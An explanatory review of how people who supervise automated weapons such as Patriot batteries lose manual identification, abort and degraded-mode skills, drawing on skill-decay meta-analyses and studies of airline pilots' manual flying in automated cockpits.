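# Loss of manual fallback and override skills among people who supervise automated weapons

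## What must the supervisor of an automated weapon still be able to do by hand?

Air-defence missile batteries, the combat systems of many warships and some armed drones can detect, classify and attack a target with very little help from their crews. Armed forces still put a person at the console to set the machine's limits, watch it, and step in when it is wrong or breaks down. Engineers call this arrangement *supervisory control*.

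A supervisor who has spent years watching a computer identify aircraft may no longer be able to identify one without it, and so may be unable to step in when needed. *Skill decay* is the loss of a skill through lack of use. *Manual fallback skills* are the ability to do by hand, or with less machine help, a task that the automation normally does. At an air-defence console, these skills are working out what a radar track is, deciding whether to fire, stopping a shot that should not happen, and keeping the battery useful when part of it fails. They do not include steering the interceptor.

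### The Patriot example

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984 and later adapted to shoot at ballistic missiles. It is a good example because *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a frank account by an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot and other Army air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

Patriot has two operating modes. In *semi-automatic mode* the weapon proposes an engagement and fires only if a person authorises it. In *automatic mode* it fires unless a person stops it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Semi-automatic mode fits step five, where the computer acts if the operator approves. Automatic mode is close to step six, where the operator has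 a limited time to veto.

Hawley described the change as a discontinuity, though it is only one step on a scale of ten. Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where the tolerance for error was very high. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered air, and its algorithms handle ambiguous cases poorly. Automatic mode is also mostly all-or-none, so operators have few chances to influence the engagement logic while it runs. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each step, so crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991.

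The crew works in a cabin called the engagement control station. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers, lists three people in it, a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator. Only the officer and the assistant work directly with the automation. The officer's main duty is to protect friendly aircraft. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides that relies on a newspaper interview for this point, the officer identifies the target and makes the decision, while the assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. A battalion centre, with its own tactical director and assistant, coordinates several batteries but has only limited control over any one of them.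 The Air Force, which is above the battalion, kept the authority to approve any Patriot shot, according to Hawley. A battery in Texas was still practising with the same type of engagement control station in July 2026, according to the 69th Air Defense Artillery Brigade's *Delta Battery conducts site establishment during operational readiness exercise* (2026).

In semi-automatic mode, no missile launches unless this crew authorises the shot. In automatic mode, the crew has to act to prevent a shot. It can halt the engagement before launch, or put the launchers on standby in advance so that the automatic logic keeps running with nothing to fire. After launch, it can still abort the missile in flight. An *override* is any human act that stops or reverses what the weapon is doing or about to do. An *engagement abort* is an override that stops an engagement already ordered or under way, before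 launch or, where the weapon allows it, in flight.

Patriot units adopted the standby hold during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after one of them had shot down a British Tornado. If the battery is in automatic mode, returning a launcher from standby to "ready" lets the system fire at once on any track it has already classified as a ballistic missile. The order to make a launcher ready is then also permission to shoot, and a supervisor who doesn't realize the battery is in automatic mode will think he is only preparing the launcher.

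If a crew freezes in semi-automatic mode, an attacker gets through, whereas in automatic mode the machine's mistake goes uncorrected. Weakened identification skills can cause harm in either mode, but a weakened ability to abort matters most in automatic mode, where aborting is the main thing the human adds.

Warships have the same structure. Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, has settings in which the crew approves each shot and others in which the ship fires on whatever meets preset criteria unless somebody intervenes. Close-in guns such as Phalanx are the last defence against an incoming anti-ship missile. Once a sailor switches them to automatic, they can search, track and fire without further orders, and the sailor has seconds to intervene. The supervisory role may also spread to target selection more widely. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting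 Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, described revised US targeting doctrine that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Three skills, each with four parts

The fallback skills that matter most for a supervisor are identifying a target without relying on the machine's label, aborting an engagement, and continuing to operate in a *degraded mode*, meaning that a sensor, data link, identification system or automatic function has been lost.

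Each of these requires several abilities. Hawley and colleagues describe air defence as a loop in which a person perceives information on a display, processes it, decides, and then moves a control. Splitting the middle of that loop in two gives four abilities: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do, and operating the controls.

The Army still describes the console operator's work as identifying, tracking and engaging threats, as in the short film *MOS 14E Patriot Fire Control Enhanced Operator / Maintainer-30 Sec* (Coyer, 2026). In practice the system labels each track, and the operator's skill in identification starts with noticing when a track's speed, height or path does not suit its label. The crew then has to diagnose the mismatch. It can send a coded electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer, call up the track's flight history,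 and ask other sources such as radar aircraft. It also has to consider whether a fault in its own radar, or something in the environment, has produced the picture. Then it decides whether the track meets the rules for firing, enters the result and tells everyone else in the chain.

Most of the soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed did not consider identification a major problem as long as they followed procedure, and some said the process had enough redundancy that no one had to identify a track alone. They expected trouble when operators knew little about how different aircraft and missiles move, when the main communications failed, or when several tasks came at once. Operators would need to identify tracks unaided in those conditions, so the soldiers' general confidence is less reassuring than it seems.

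To abort an engagement, the supervisor must notice that it is under way, know which mode the system is in, quickly judge whether the target is really hostile, decide whether to stop, and then operate the control, which is the easy part. Some operators turn off or ignore alerts, or adjust a setting and forget to return to the right mode. The decision is unpleasant because the possible losses are so unequal. Bertuccelli compared thousands of possible deaths from a missile that gets through with fewer than ten from a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft, though the second figure would be much higher for an airliner.

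When a system is degraded, even noticing the failure is difficult. Hawley and colleagues cite a warning by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that an automatic controller can compensate for a failing component so well that nobody sees the failure until it is too late to correct. Once the crew notices a failure, it has to work out which information it can no longer trust, decide which tasks to take over and whether to stay in the fight, and then switch to backup communications, clear faults, and turn and reload launchers. Often one person ends up doing two jobs. Soldiers regarded this "double-hatting" as inevitable and said it went badly when the operator did not understand the other person's tasks.

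The engineer Jens Rasmussen divided control work into three kinds, which gives a reason to expect that the supervisor's skills will fade at different rates. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, as when a practised operator presses the right switches to abort. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule, such as the criteria for self-defence. Knowledge-based behaviour is conscious problem-solving where no rule fits, as when an operator realises that a "missile" is an artefact of radar interference, having never met one before. Automation takes over most of the skill-based work and a good deal of the rule-based work, as Hawley and colleagues point out, and leaves the human mainly with the knowledge-based work, which drills exercise least. A drill that starts with an instructor calling for an abort exercises the hands and perhaps the memory for a procedure, but it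 gives no practice in noticing that an abort is necessary.

Automation reduces how often crew members need to talk to each other, and Hawley and colleagues warn that their ability to coordinate can decay until they lose it. A crew could therefore fail even if each operator remained competent.

### Four reasons why a supervisor fails to step in

When a supervisor does not stop a bad engagement, skill lost through lack of practice is one of four possible explanations, and a refresher course would not fix all of them.

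The supervisor's manual skills may have decayed. Hawley and colleagues note that people may lose proficiency when automation removes them from direct control and they do less hands-on work, and they cite pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls.

Some operators may never have had the manual skills. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Something like this seems to have happened with Patriot. Hawley thought that the training was too short for such a complex system, and that the Army moved people out of hands-on posts before they became proficient. The 15 operators interviewed by Drzymala and colleagues averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience, compared with 13 for the eight trainers. Soldiers also said they had learned much of what they knew about the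 system by studying it themselves, particularly on deployment, so an operator who has not yet deployed has little skill to lose.

A third possibility is that the operator has the skill but does not use it, through inattention or misplaced trust. Laboratory work that Hawley and colleagues cite found that even motivated people struggle to watch a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour, whereas Patriot operators in theatre typically work 12 to 24 hours at a stretch. A general at the Army's air-defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Part of that panic is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has been watching a process intervenes more slowly and less effectively than one who has been controlling it. Misplaced trust develops when an operator has seen the system get it right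 so many times that they stop making the checks that would catch an error.

Finally, the operators may have had no time or no good information. Bertuccelli gave rough figures of 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 to verify and identify the target, and 20 to choose a launcher and load data into the missile, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds before the defenders fire. An Al Samoud, one of Iraq's shorter-range missiles, flew for three to four minutes. That schedule leaves a little time for doubt, but several missiles arriving together may leave none. If the screen shows a false track and no other source contradicts it, greater skill won't help the operator recognize the error.

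Drzymala and colleagues asked Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by the damage each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works averaged 6.9, the highest of the eight. Accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought averaged 3.0, near the bottom. That favours the "never acquired" explanation, but these are opinions from a small group, and the Army had stressed throughout their training that uncritical acceptance is dangerous in firing decisions. People who have heard a warning many times may well think they are immune to the problem. The experienced warrant officers in the group worried more about uncritical acceptance than the others did.

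In principle, a few comparisons could distinguish the causes of failure. If an operator passed a test after training but fails the same test a year later, when rested, warned and given enough time, the skill has decayed. If he passes under those conditions but fails at the end of a long quiet shift, the cause is attention or trust. If nobody can pass in the time available, the task itself is the problem. These comparisons require a baseline score, because without one, decay can't be distinguished from poor initial training.

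### Why practice is scarce

According to Hawley and colleagues, operators must be able to work in both automatic and manual modes, which adds to their training. In automatic mode, though, the system does the job for them, so they lose the manual practice they need.

In most years, most crews hardly ever fight a real engagement. In August 2026, however, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* described American air defenders as facing the largest air and missile defence fight in the nation's history, so some crews have had far more real work than their predecessors. But combat gives a crew practice only in the tasks it performs there. A crew that engages ballistic missiles in automatic mode gains experience in supervising that mode, and may go through a whole campaign without overruling a label.

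The third obstacle is that crews cannot rehearse the important errors live. No army will use a real interceptor and a real airliner to test whether a trainee can spot a wrong identification. Crews have to practise on simulators instead, and Hawley and colleagues note that designers cannot simulate a fault they do not know about. In 2004 Bertuccelli listed false radar targets among the things for which console simulators did not train crews. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Long quiet watches are also hard to reproduce, and Drzymala and colleagues found that soldiers do not usually stand them until they deploy.

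### Current, proficient, certified

Armed forces use three easily confused terms in their records of who may sit at the console. *Currency* means having performed a task recently enough to satisfy a rule, however well or badly. *Proficiency* means performing the task to a stated standard when tested. *Certification* is a unit's or service's formal finding that a person or crew may do the job.

Currency and proficiency can easily differ. An assistant who botched an abort drill last week is current but not proficient. An officer back from six months at a desk may still be proficient although his currency has lapsed. A certificate records a judgement made on one day about the tasks that somebody chose to test.

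The choice of tasks matters most for Patriot. In Hawley's account, training before 2003 concentrated on certifying crews for the operational rotation, and readiness was in practice judged by whether they executed rote drills correctly. A crew could be certified, and current and proficient in those drills, without ever having had to decide whether the machine was wrong.

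## How fast do skills fade when nobody uses them?

The value of a year-old certificate depends on how quickly the skills behind it fade. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1900s, when some of them taught themselves to type or juggle, stopped for months or years, and tried again. The basic design has changed little. Researchers train people on a task, test them at the end of training, keep them away from it for a while, and test them again. The time between the last practice and the next test is the *retention interval*. Very few of these studies involved anyone supervising a weapon, so the general figures are only a starting point for estimating how quickly air-defence operators lose their skills.

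To compare a typing test with a surgical drill, researchers convert each result into an *effect size*, written d:

d = (average at the later test − average at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. A negative d means that people got worse. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, an average person after a decline of d = −0.38 is at about the 35th percentile of the freshly trained group, so roughly 65% of newly trained people would do better. At d = −1 the average person is at the 16th percentile, and at d = −1.4 at about the 8th.

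A large d does not always mean a serious loss. Suppose trained operators finish an abort drill in about ten seconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a second. If they average ten and a half seconds a year later, their times have slipped by a full standard deviation (d = 1), but the extra half second may make no difference in a real engagement. On a task where scores vary widely, the same d would mean a larger drop in performance, which could be dangerous.

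### The average curve

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pools 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Without use, skills declined by 0.08 of a standard deviation a month when researchers scored accuracy, and by 0.06 when they scored speed or a mixture of the two. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores if the skill went unused.

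In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, an earlier version of the same analysis with slightly different counts, Tatel (2023) fitted a straight line to d against months since training for each type of score. The accuracy line starts at −0.25 and falls by about 0.08 a month, which gives a loss of 0.72 standard deviations after six months. Training had raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, so about half the gain has gone by then. On this line, the whole gain is gone a little after 15 months. The same loss takes about 27 months for speed and about 30 for mixed scores.

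The table gives Tatel's predicted losses. The percentiles in brackets, calculated from the normal curve, show where the average person would rank in the freshly trained group after each loss.

| Months without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.48 (32nd) | −0.33 (37th) | −0.77 (22nd) |
| 6 | −0.72 (24th) | −0.52 (30th) | −0.96 (17th) |
| 12 | −1.18 (12th) | −0.90 (18th) | −1.33 (9th) |
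| 24 | −2.12 (2nd) | −1.66 (5th) | −2.07 (2nd) |

The lower rows are based on few studies. Of the 493 retention intervals in the main analysis, 44% were shorter than a week, 29 were longer than six months and only 14 were longer than a year. For accuracy, Tatel also chose a straight line over curves that fitted the data better, because the curves implied that skill would at some point recover without practice.

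The length of the gap also accounted for only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results, 5% for speed and 15% for mixed scores. Two skills that both go unused for a year can fade by very different amounts, so the average curve is a poor guide to any one skill.

The best-known earlier estimate came from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), which collected 189 data points from 53 articles. Its abstract reports a loss of d = −0.01 immediately after training, rising to −1.4 after more than a year. In the detailed results, the loss does not grow steadily with time. It averaged −1.01 in the first week, −1.52 in the second, −0.65 between one and three months, −1.39 between three and six months, and −1.27 beyond a year. The figures for the first day and for more than a year each came from three data points.

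They also wrote that after a year the average participant was performing at less than 92% of their earlier level. That misreads d, which shows how the average participant ranks against freshly trained people. At d = −1.4, about 92% of freshly trained people would outperform the average participant, who might still have most of the skill or very little of it.

Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same period, but kept only *procedural* skills (learned actions that involve movement). The loss in accuracy was smaller than in the 1998 analysis during the first week (−0.13) and larger beyond a year (−2.51), though the second figure came from only seven data points. Tatel thought the first-week difference might come from the tasks in the older set, which included memorising nonsense syllables.

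A narrower meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues covered only training relevant to organisations. Its 111 effects averaged −0.38. Losses were tiny within a day of training and ranged from −0.24 to −0.84 after that, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. These results could still fit Tatel's straight line, because none of the studies had a gap longer than 180 days. Over that period Tatel's accuracy line falls by only about half a standard deviation, and differences between tasks could easily hide a slope that shallow.

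Hands-on skills therefore seem to survive the first weeks better than the 1998 figures suggested. But after a year without practice, the average loss in both large analyses was around a standard deviation or more.

### What speeds or slows the loss

Reviewers before 1998 generally thought that the amount of original training mattered most. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review written at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes several experiments that support this view. Youngling and colleagues gave people 60 or 120 practice trials on simulated space missions, and the group with 60 lost about twice as much skill over the following months. Melnick studied *overlearning*, which means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard, by having students learn to balance on an unstable platform. Four weeks later, students who had done twice as much extra practice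 as they had needed to reach the standard were better than those who had stopped on reaching it.

The advantage of overlearning may fade with time. In a tracking task that Ammons and colleagues set for students, those who had practised for one hour and those who had practised for eight performed no differently after two years. The meta-analyses add little evidence. Only 30 of the 178 data points that Arthur and colleagues analysed in 1998 included any information on overlearning, and Tatel found no clear result for the number of training trials. The case for overlearning is reasonable, but it rests mostly on small experiments with short gaps between training and testing. If overlearning does slow skill loss, operators given the short Patriot training that Hawley criticised would start with less skill and lose it faster.

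Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 analysis, the average loss was 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as perceiving, solving problems and deciding, and 0.75 for physical ones. After the break, the average person scored at about the 13th percentile of pre-break performance on cognitive tasks and the 23rd on physical ones. Wang and colleagues found the greatest losses on tasks with moderate mental demands and minimal physical ones, which describes work at an air-defence console fairly well.

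The 2025 meta-analysis can't settle this because it covers only skills with a motor component. Tatel excluded tasks such as letter detection and visual search, and spoken answers or multiple-choice tests would not have qualified either. The curve therefore doesn't cover naming an aircraft from its outline, or much of the work of noticing and diagnosing a mislabelled track. It is a better guide to whether operators can still work the controls than to whether they can still tell when to use them.

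Mental practice may help people keep their skills. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people practised mentally during the gap, and cited evidence that mental practice helps with cognitive tasks more than physical ones. Crews who talk through difficult engagements between shifts may lose less skill than the 1998 figures suggest.

Older flight research also found that skill at following procedures fades faster than skill at steering. Gawron reported an experiment by Sitterley and Berge on controlling a space vehicle from launch to orbit. Continuous control held up fairly well for about three months, but performance on procedures had degraded strongly after one month and fell sharply again at four. In instrument flying, Mengelkoch and colleagues found that people lost more on procedures than on tracking, and more on emergency procedures than on dynamic ones. An air-defence supervisor's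 fallback work consists largely of procedures and judgements, the kinds of skill that fared worse.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that skills fade faster on tasks with more steps. Tatel rated tasks for several kinds of complexity, including roughly how many distinct acts each involved, and people generally retained the more complex tasks better. Gawron described an industrial painting process with 83 sequential steps and 24 numerical settings, on which a 70-day gap had no significant effect.

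Tatel's result is not enough to infer that a complicated weapon protects its operators from forgetting, because the result has at least two other explanations. Real-world tasks were more complex than laboratory ones, and people retained them better, perhaps because they cared more about them. Complex tasks also take longer to test, which gives people time to relearn them during the test.

People also remember better when the test resembles the setting in which they learned, because familiar surroundings prompt the right response. In the 1998 analysis, the average loss was −0.94 when the two settings matched and −2.07 when they differed, although the second figure comes from only four data points. The loss was also slightly smaller for recognising a right answer than for recalling one unaided, at −0.85 against −0.96.

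Training equipment need not look or work exactly like the real thing. Grimsley trained 60 Army recruits on a working missile launch control station, an unpowered one, or a reproduction, and all three groups lost about the same amount of skill. Gawron called the result unexpected. It suggests that operators need the right sequence of prompts, which cheap equipment can supply. But a sensor failure or a false track can remove the usual prompts or replace them with misleading ones, so an operator who does well on a familiar drill may have relied on cues that would be missing when he most needed the skill.

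The 1998 analysis found much greater losses in accuracy (−1.00) than in speed (−0.32). In Tatel's newer work, the monthly rates of loss for the two are not statistically different, although people lose their accuracy gains sooner because those gains start out smaller.

Speed and accuracy are hard to assess separately because people can trade one for the other. Someone returning after a long break may slow down to avoid mistakes, and a test that records only errors would miss the loss of skill. An air-defence operator who has perhaps a minute to decide has little room to slow down, so lost skill will show up as a wrong decision or a late one.

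Occasional practice appears to slow the loss of accuracy. Tatel found that accuracy fell by about 0.06 of a standard deviation a month less in studies where people had some chance to perform the task during the gap, including in earlier retention tests, than in other studies. Only about a tenth of the accuracy results came from studies with such practice, and Tatel found no clear benefit for speed.

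A little practice may preserve skills much less well than regular work does. Gawron described a comparison by Caines and Danoff of military pilots who flew as part of their duties with others who flew only to maintain proficiency. The second group had more deficiencies in almost everything they did, from take-off to bombing, and the most in tasks that required handling a lot of information while controlling the aircraft. Pilots who had spent two or more years on proficiency flying did worse than those who had spent less. The groups may have differed from the start, but the result is a reason not to assume that pilots who are current are also proficient.

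### Crews

Researchers have barely studied how crews lose the ability to work together. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, searched for papers from 2012 to mid-2024 and found 67 on skill decay in individuals and three on decay in teams. They then ran an experiment with 27 teams of three students.

The students played a simulation of an explosion on an oil rig, in missions of up to ten minutes. In team missions, one student controlled the rig workers, another the helicopters and the third the boats. In solo missions, each student controlled all three. They trained for five hours over two days and returned after an average of 73 days. Of the returning teams, 17 played a solo mission before playing together, and the other ten began with a team mission.

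Teams that restarted together dropped from 207 points to 114, out of a possible 600. Teams whose members had first played one mission alone dropped only from 234 to 199. Solo scores fell by about 54 points whether students restarted alone or as a team. Playing alone made each student relearn all the roles, which helped the team afterwards, while team play refreshed each student in only one role and did little for later solo performance.

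Part of that difference is warm-up, since the students who began alone had already played one mission when they took the team test. The groups were small, and the participants were about 19 years old. A guide to the task stayed on a second screen throughout, so nobody had to remember the basics unaided. Even so, the result fits the Patriot soldiers' experience of double-hatting.

Other team experiments are less alarming. Arthur and colleagues cited their earlier study using a command-and-control simulation, in which both individuals and teams lost little skill over an eight-week gap (−0.11 and −0.12). They also described work by Cooke and colleagues on three-person crews in a simulated drone task. The crews' coordination slipped after a gap of ten weeks or less, but they soon recovered it. Changes in how the members interacted explained more of the drop in team performance than individual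 competence did, which gives some support to Hawley and colleagues' worry about crew coordination.

### Skills come back quickly, but the first attempt suffers

People usually relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the time or practice saved *savings*. In the oil-rig experiment, both solo and team scores passed their end-of-training level within two more sessions. A review by Gardlin and Sitterley, cited by Gawron, concluded that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the trials they had needed to reach it. Commercial pilots whose flying had deteriorated needed about 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

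Tatel cited research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the ability to follow the procedures for operating a gunner's position or a missile launcher.

A crew that knows a deployment is coming can take advantage of savings, the faster relearning of a skill once known. A crew that gets no warning has a minute or two at most before it must fire, so it doesn't help that an operator would have got it right on the third attempt.

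Savings also distort the research because many researchers average a person's score over several attempts, and by the later ones the person has begun to relearn. Averaging hides how well people do on the first attempt, which can be critical. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation, Tatel's example, the quality of the first compressions may decide whether the patient lives. Of the 1,352 effect sizes Tatel coded, 378 showed people improving during the gap, and 122 of those came after more than a week without regular use. Tatel suggested that relearning during the test, unrecorded practice, and trade-offs between speed and accuracy could all have hidden real losses. The average drop on a first attempt is therefore probably larger than the curve implies, and the first attempt is what matters when an operator has to abort an engagement.

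Average losses are also hard to turn into pass rates, which an armed force needs to know if it certifies crews. The pass rate depends on where the force sets the standard and how far above it people started. Tatel had to leave out studies that reported only how many people still met a standard, because those figures don't show how far performance had dropped. In one study that Tatel cited, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certifying.

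The evidence is thinnest for rare emergencies. Military and transport tasks together supplied only 66 of the 829 accuracy results in Tatel's main analysis. The flight experiments included emergency procedures, but the researchers measured how well participants carried out procedures they had already learned. Those results are of little use in predicting whether a supervisor would notice, unprompted, that the machine was wrong.

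## Does working with automation itself wear skills down?

Most of the skill-loss curves come from people who stopped doing a task altogether. Supervisors of automated weapons instead spend whole shifts watching a machine do the task, and it isn't obvious how that affects their own skill. Watching might keep the skill fresh, do nothing for it, or teach them to stop paying attention.

Airline pilots are in much the same position. They fly constantly, but computers do much of the work that pilots once did themselves. In the older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, pilots learned to fly on instruments and then did no flying for four months. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, instead tested 16 airline pilots who had averaged 623 hours in the air over the previous year.

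### Bainbridge's argument

The usual reason for expecting skill loss goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She wrote that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can and leave him to do the jobs they couldn't work out how to automate and to watch the rest.

When the automation fails, the operator has to steady the process by hand and find the fault, and both abilities depend on use. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with very few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Disuse most affects the size and timing of adjustments, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a novice. He then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.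 His knowledge also fades, because people readily recall what they use often and learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result.

An operator takes over from an automated system only when something is already wrong. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, and probably has neither. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to take over, may need the largest investment in training.

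Monitoring a computer is also hard. If it decides faster than a person and weighs more information, the person can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cited an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

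Bainbridge did not measure skill loss in supervisors. She had good grounds for saying that unused skills fade, but how much a supervisor loses depends on how much practice the job still provides. Casner and colleagues pointed out that airline pilots still get practice in two ways. Many airlines let them switch the automation off now and then, and standard procedure requires them to check what the computers are doing, for instance by roughly calculating for themselves where to begin the descent.

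### Losing track, losing the skill, losing the will

A supervisor who takes over badly may have lost track of the situation, lost the skill, or lost the willingness to act without the machine's help. These look alike to an observer, and people tend to call all of them "deskilling".

People who supervise an automated system can lose track of the situation, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In Bainbridge's account, someone actively controlling a process remembers the results of predictions and decisions he has already made about it, and these take time to build up. Operators of manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been watching and must act quickly has very little information to go on. This kind of loss is temporary, so given time to catch up, the same person may do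 the job well without retraining, but a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile does not have that time.

Someone with a lasting loss of skill still does the task worse than before, even after catching up on what is happening. A loss of willingness to work by hand shows up only when people have a choice. For example, a pilot may fly well by hand when an examiner orders it but keep using the autopilot on ordinary days.

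### How well pilots still fly by hand

Casner and colleagues recruited volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. In a full flight simulator, they flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot gives up the landing and climbs away. Sometimes they moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. At other times they had only the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data.

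Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised raw-data flying even sometimes, yet the group mostly managed it. On arrival they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments, missed their altitude by more than 300 feet on five, and missed their speed by more than ten knots on seven. There was no significant difference on arrival between flying by hand and using full automation. The pilots flew the approach only by hand, and having the flight director made no significant difference there. They had more trouble with the missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and two of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' control skills rusty but largely intact.

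Other researchers found more damage. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline transport licence. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested 57 Airbus pilots from one European airline. The airline rostered pilots chosen at random, because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. (Two captains reported sick, and volunteers replaced them.)

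The scenario forced pilots to return to manual control. Each pilot came back from a rest break 25 minutes before the planned landing and had to abandon the first approach. A scripted fault then disabled the autopilot, and the pilot had to land by hand on raw data. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains and two of the 30 short-haul first officers went outside the licensing limits on the way down. Measurement began only when the pilot had lined up with the runway's guide beam, some time after the fault, so the results reflect flying skill more than the first moments of confusion.

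Haslbeck and colleagues disagree with Casner and colleagues partly because they measured error differently. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues used the licensing limit of one dot on the scale, which a pilot reaches much sooner, so their test could reveal a loss of hand-flying skill that the looser standard would miss.

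The two Airbus groups differed in much more than practice. The captains were about 50 years old and flew the A340, while the first officers were about 30 and flew the A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. The captains' last two simulator sessions had dealt more with command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap.

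*Flying the Needles* (2016) removes some of these doubts with a larger test of 126 randomly selected pilots, divided into four groups of captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered more than years since flight school or total flight hours. Age and rank no longer look like the main explanation, but aircraft type may still play a part because long-haul and short-haul pilots usually fly different aircraft.

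Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had reached a similar result. An examiner watched pilots of automated airliners fly a demanding task by hand and judged a significant proportion of them poor. Their performance, especially in holding speed, correlated much more with recent hand-flying than with long-term experience, though good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. If the same holds at an air-defence console, a trainer's 13 years with Patriot would protect his skills less than recent hard practice would.

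These results show that skill declines when practice is scarce, but not that automation itself causes the decline. The long-haul captains in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6, though both groups flew highly automated aircraft. Long-haul pilots make few landings because their flights are long, regardless of how much they use the autopilot. A 1995 experiment by Veillette, summarised by Haslbeck and colleagues, tested the effect of automation more directly. When flying by hand, pilots used to automated cockpits strayed significantly further from the ideal flight path than pilots used to conventional ones.

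### How well pilots still think without the computer

Casner and colleagues also took away the flight management computer, which stores the planned route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from point to point. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons. All 16 said they had practised this thoroughly in their first training, and none still practised it.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. After that, seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where they should have abandoned the landing. Six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away, four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Only one pilot made no errors in the exercise.

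The pilots still knew how to work the equipment. But they failed to check the chart from time to time, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next, tasks the computer had been doing for them for years.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument faults, then gave the pilots three such faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

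| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Flew into trouble | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 (off altitude) | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 6 (off heading) | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 (stall warning) | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the problems, but they had trouble with the steps needed to fix them. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

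When the altimeter was faulty, twelve pilots followed it and disregarded the flight director. They were willing to overrule the automation, but did so when they should have trusted it. At an air-defence console, the equivalent mistake would be aborting a sound engagement because of a bad reading elsewhere on the screen.

Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suspected that this training covers only a few familiar failures.

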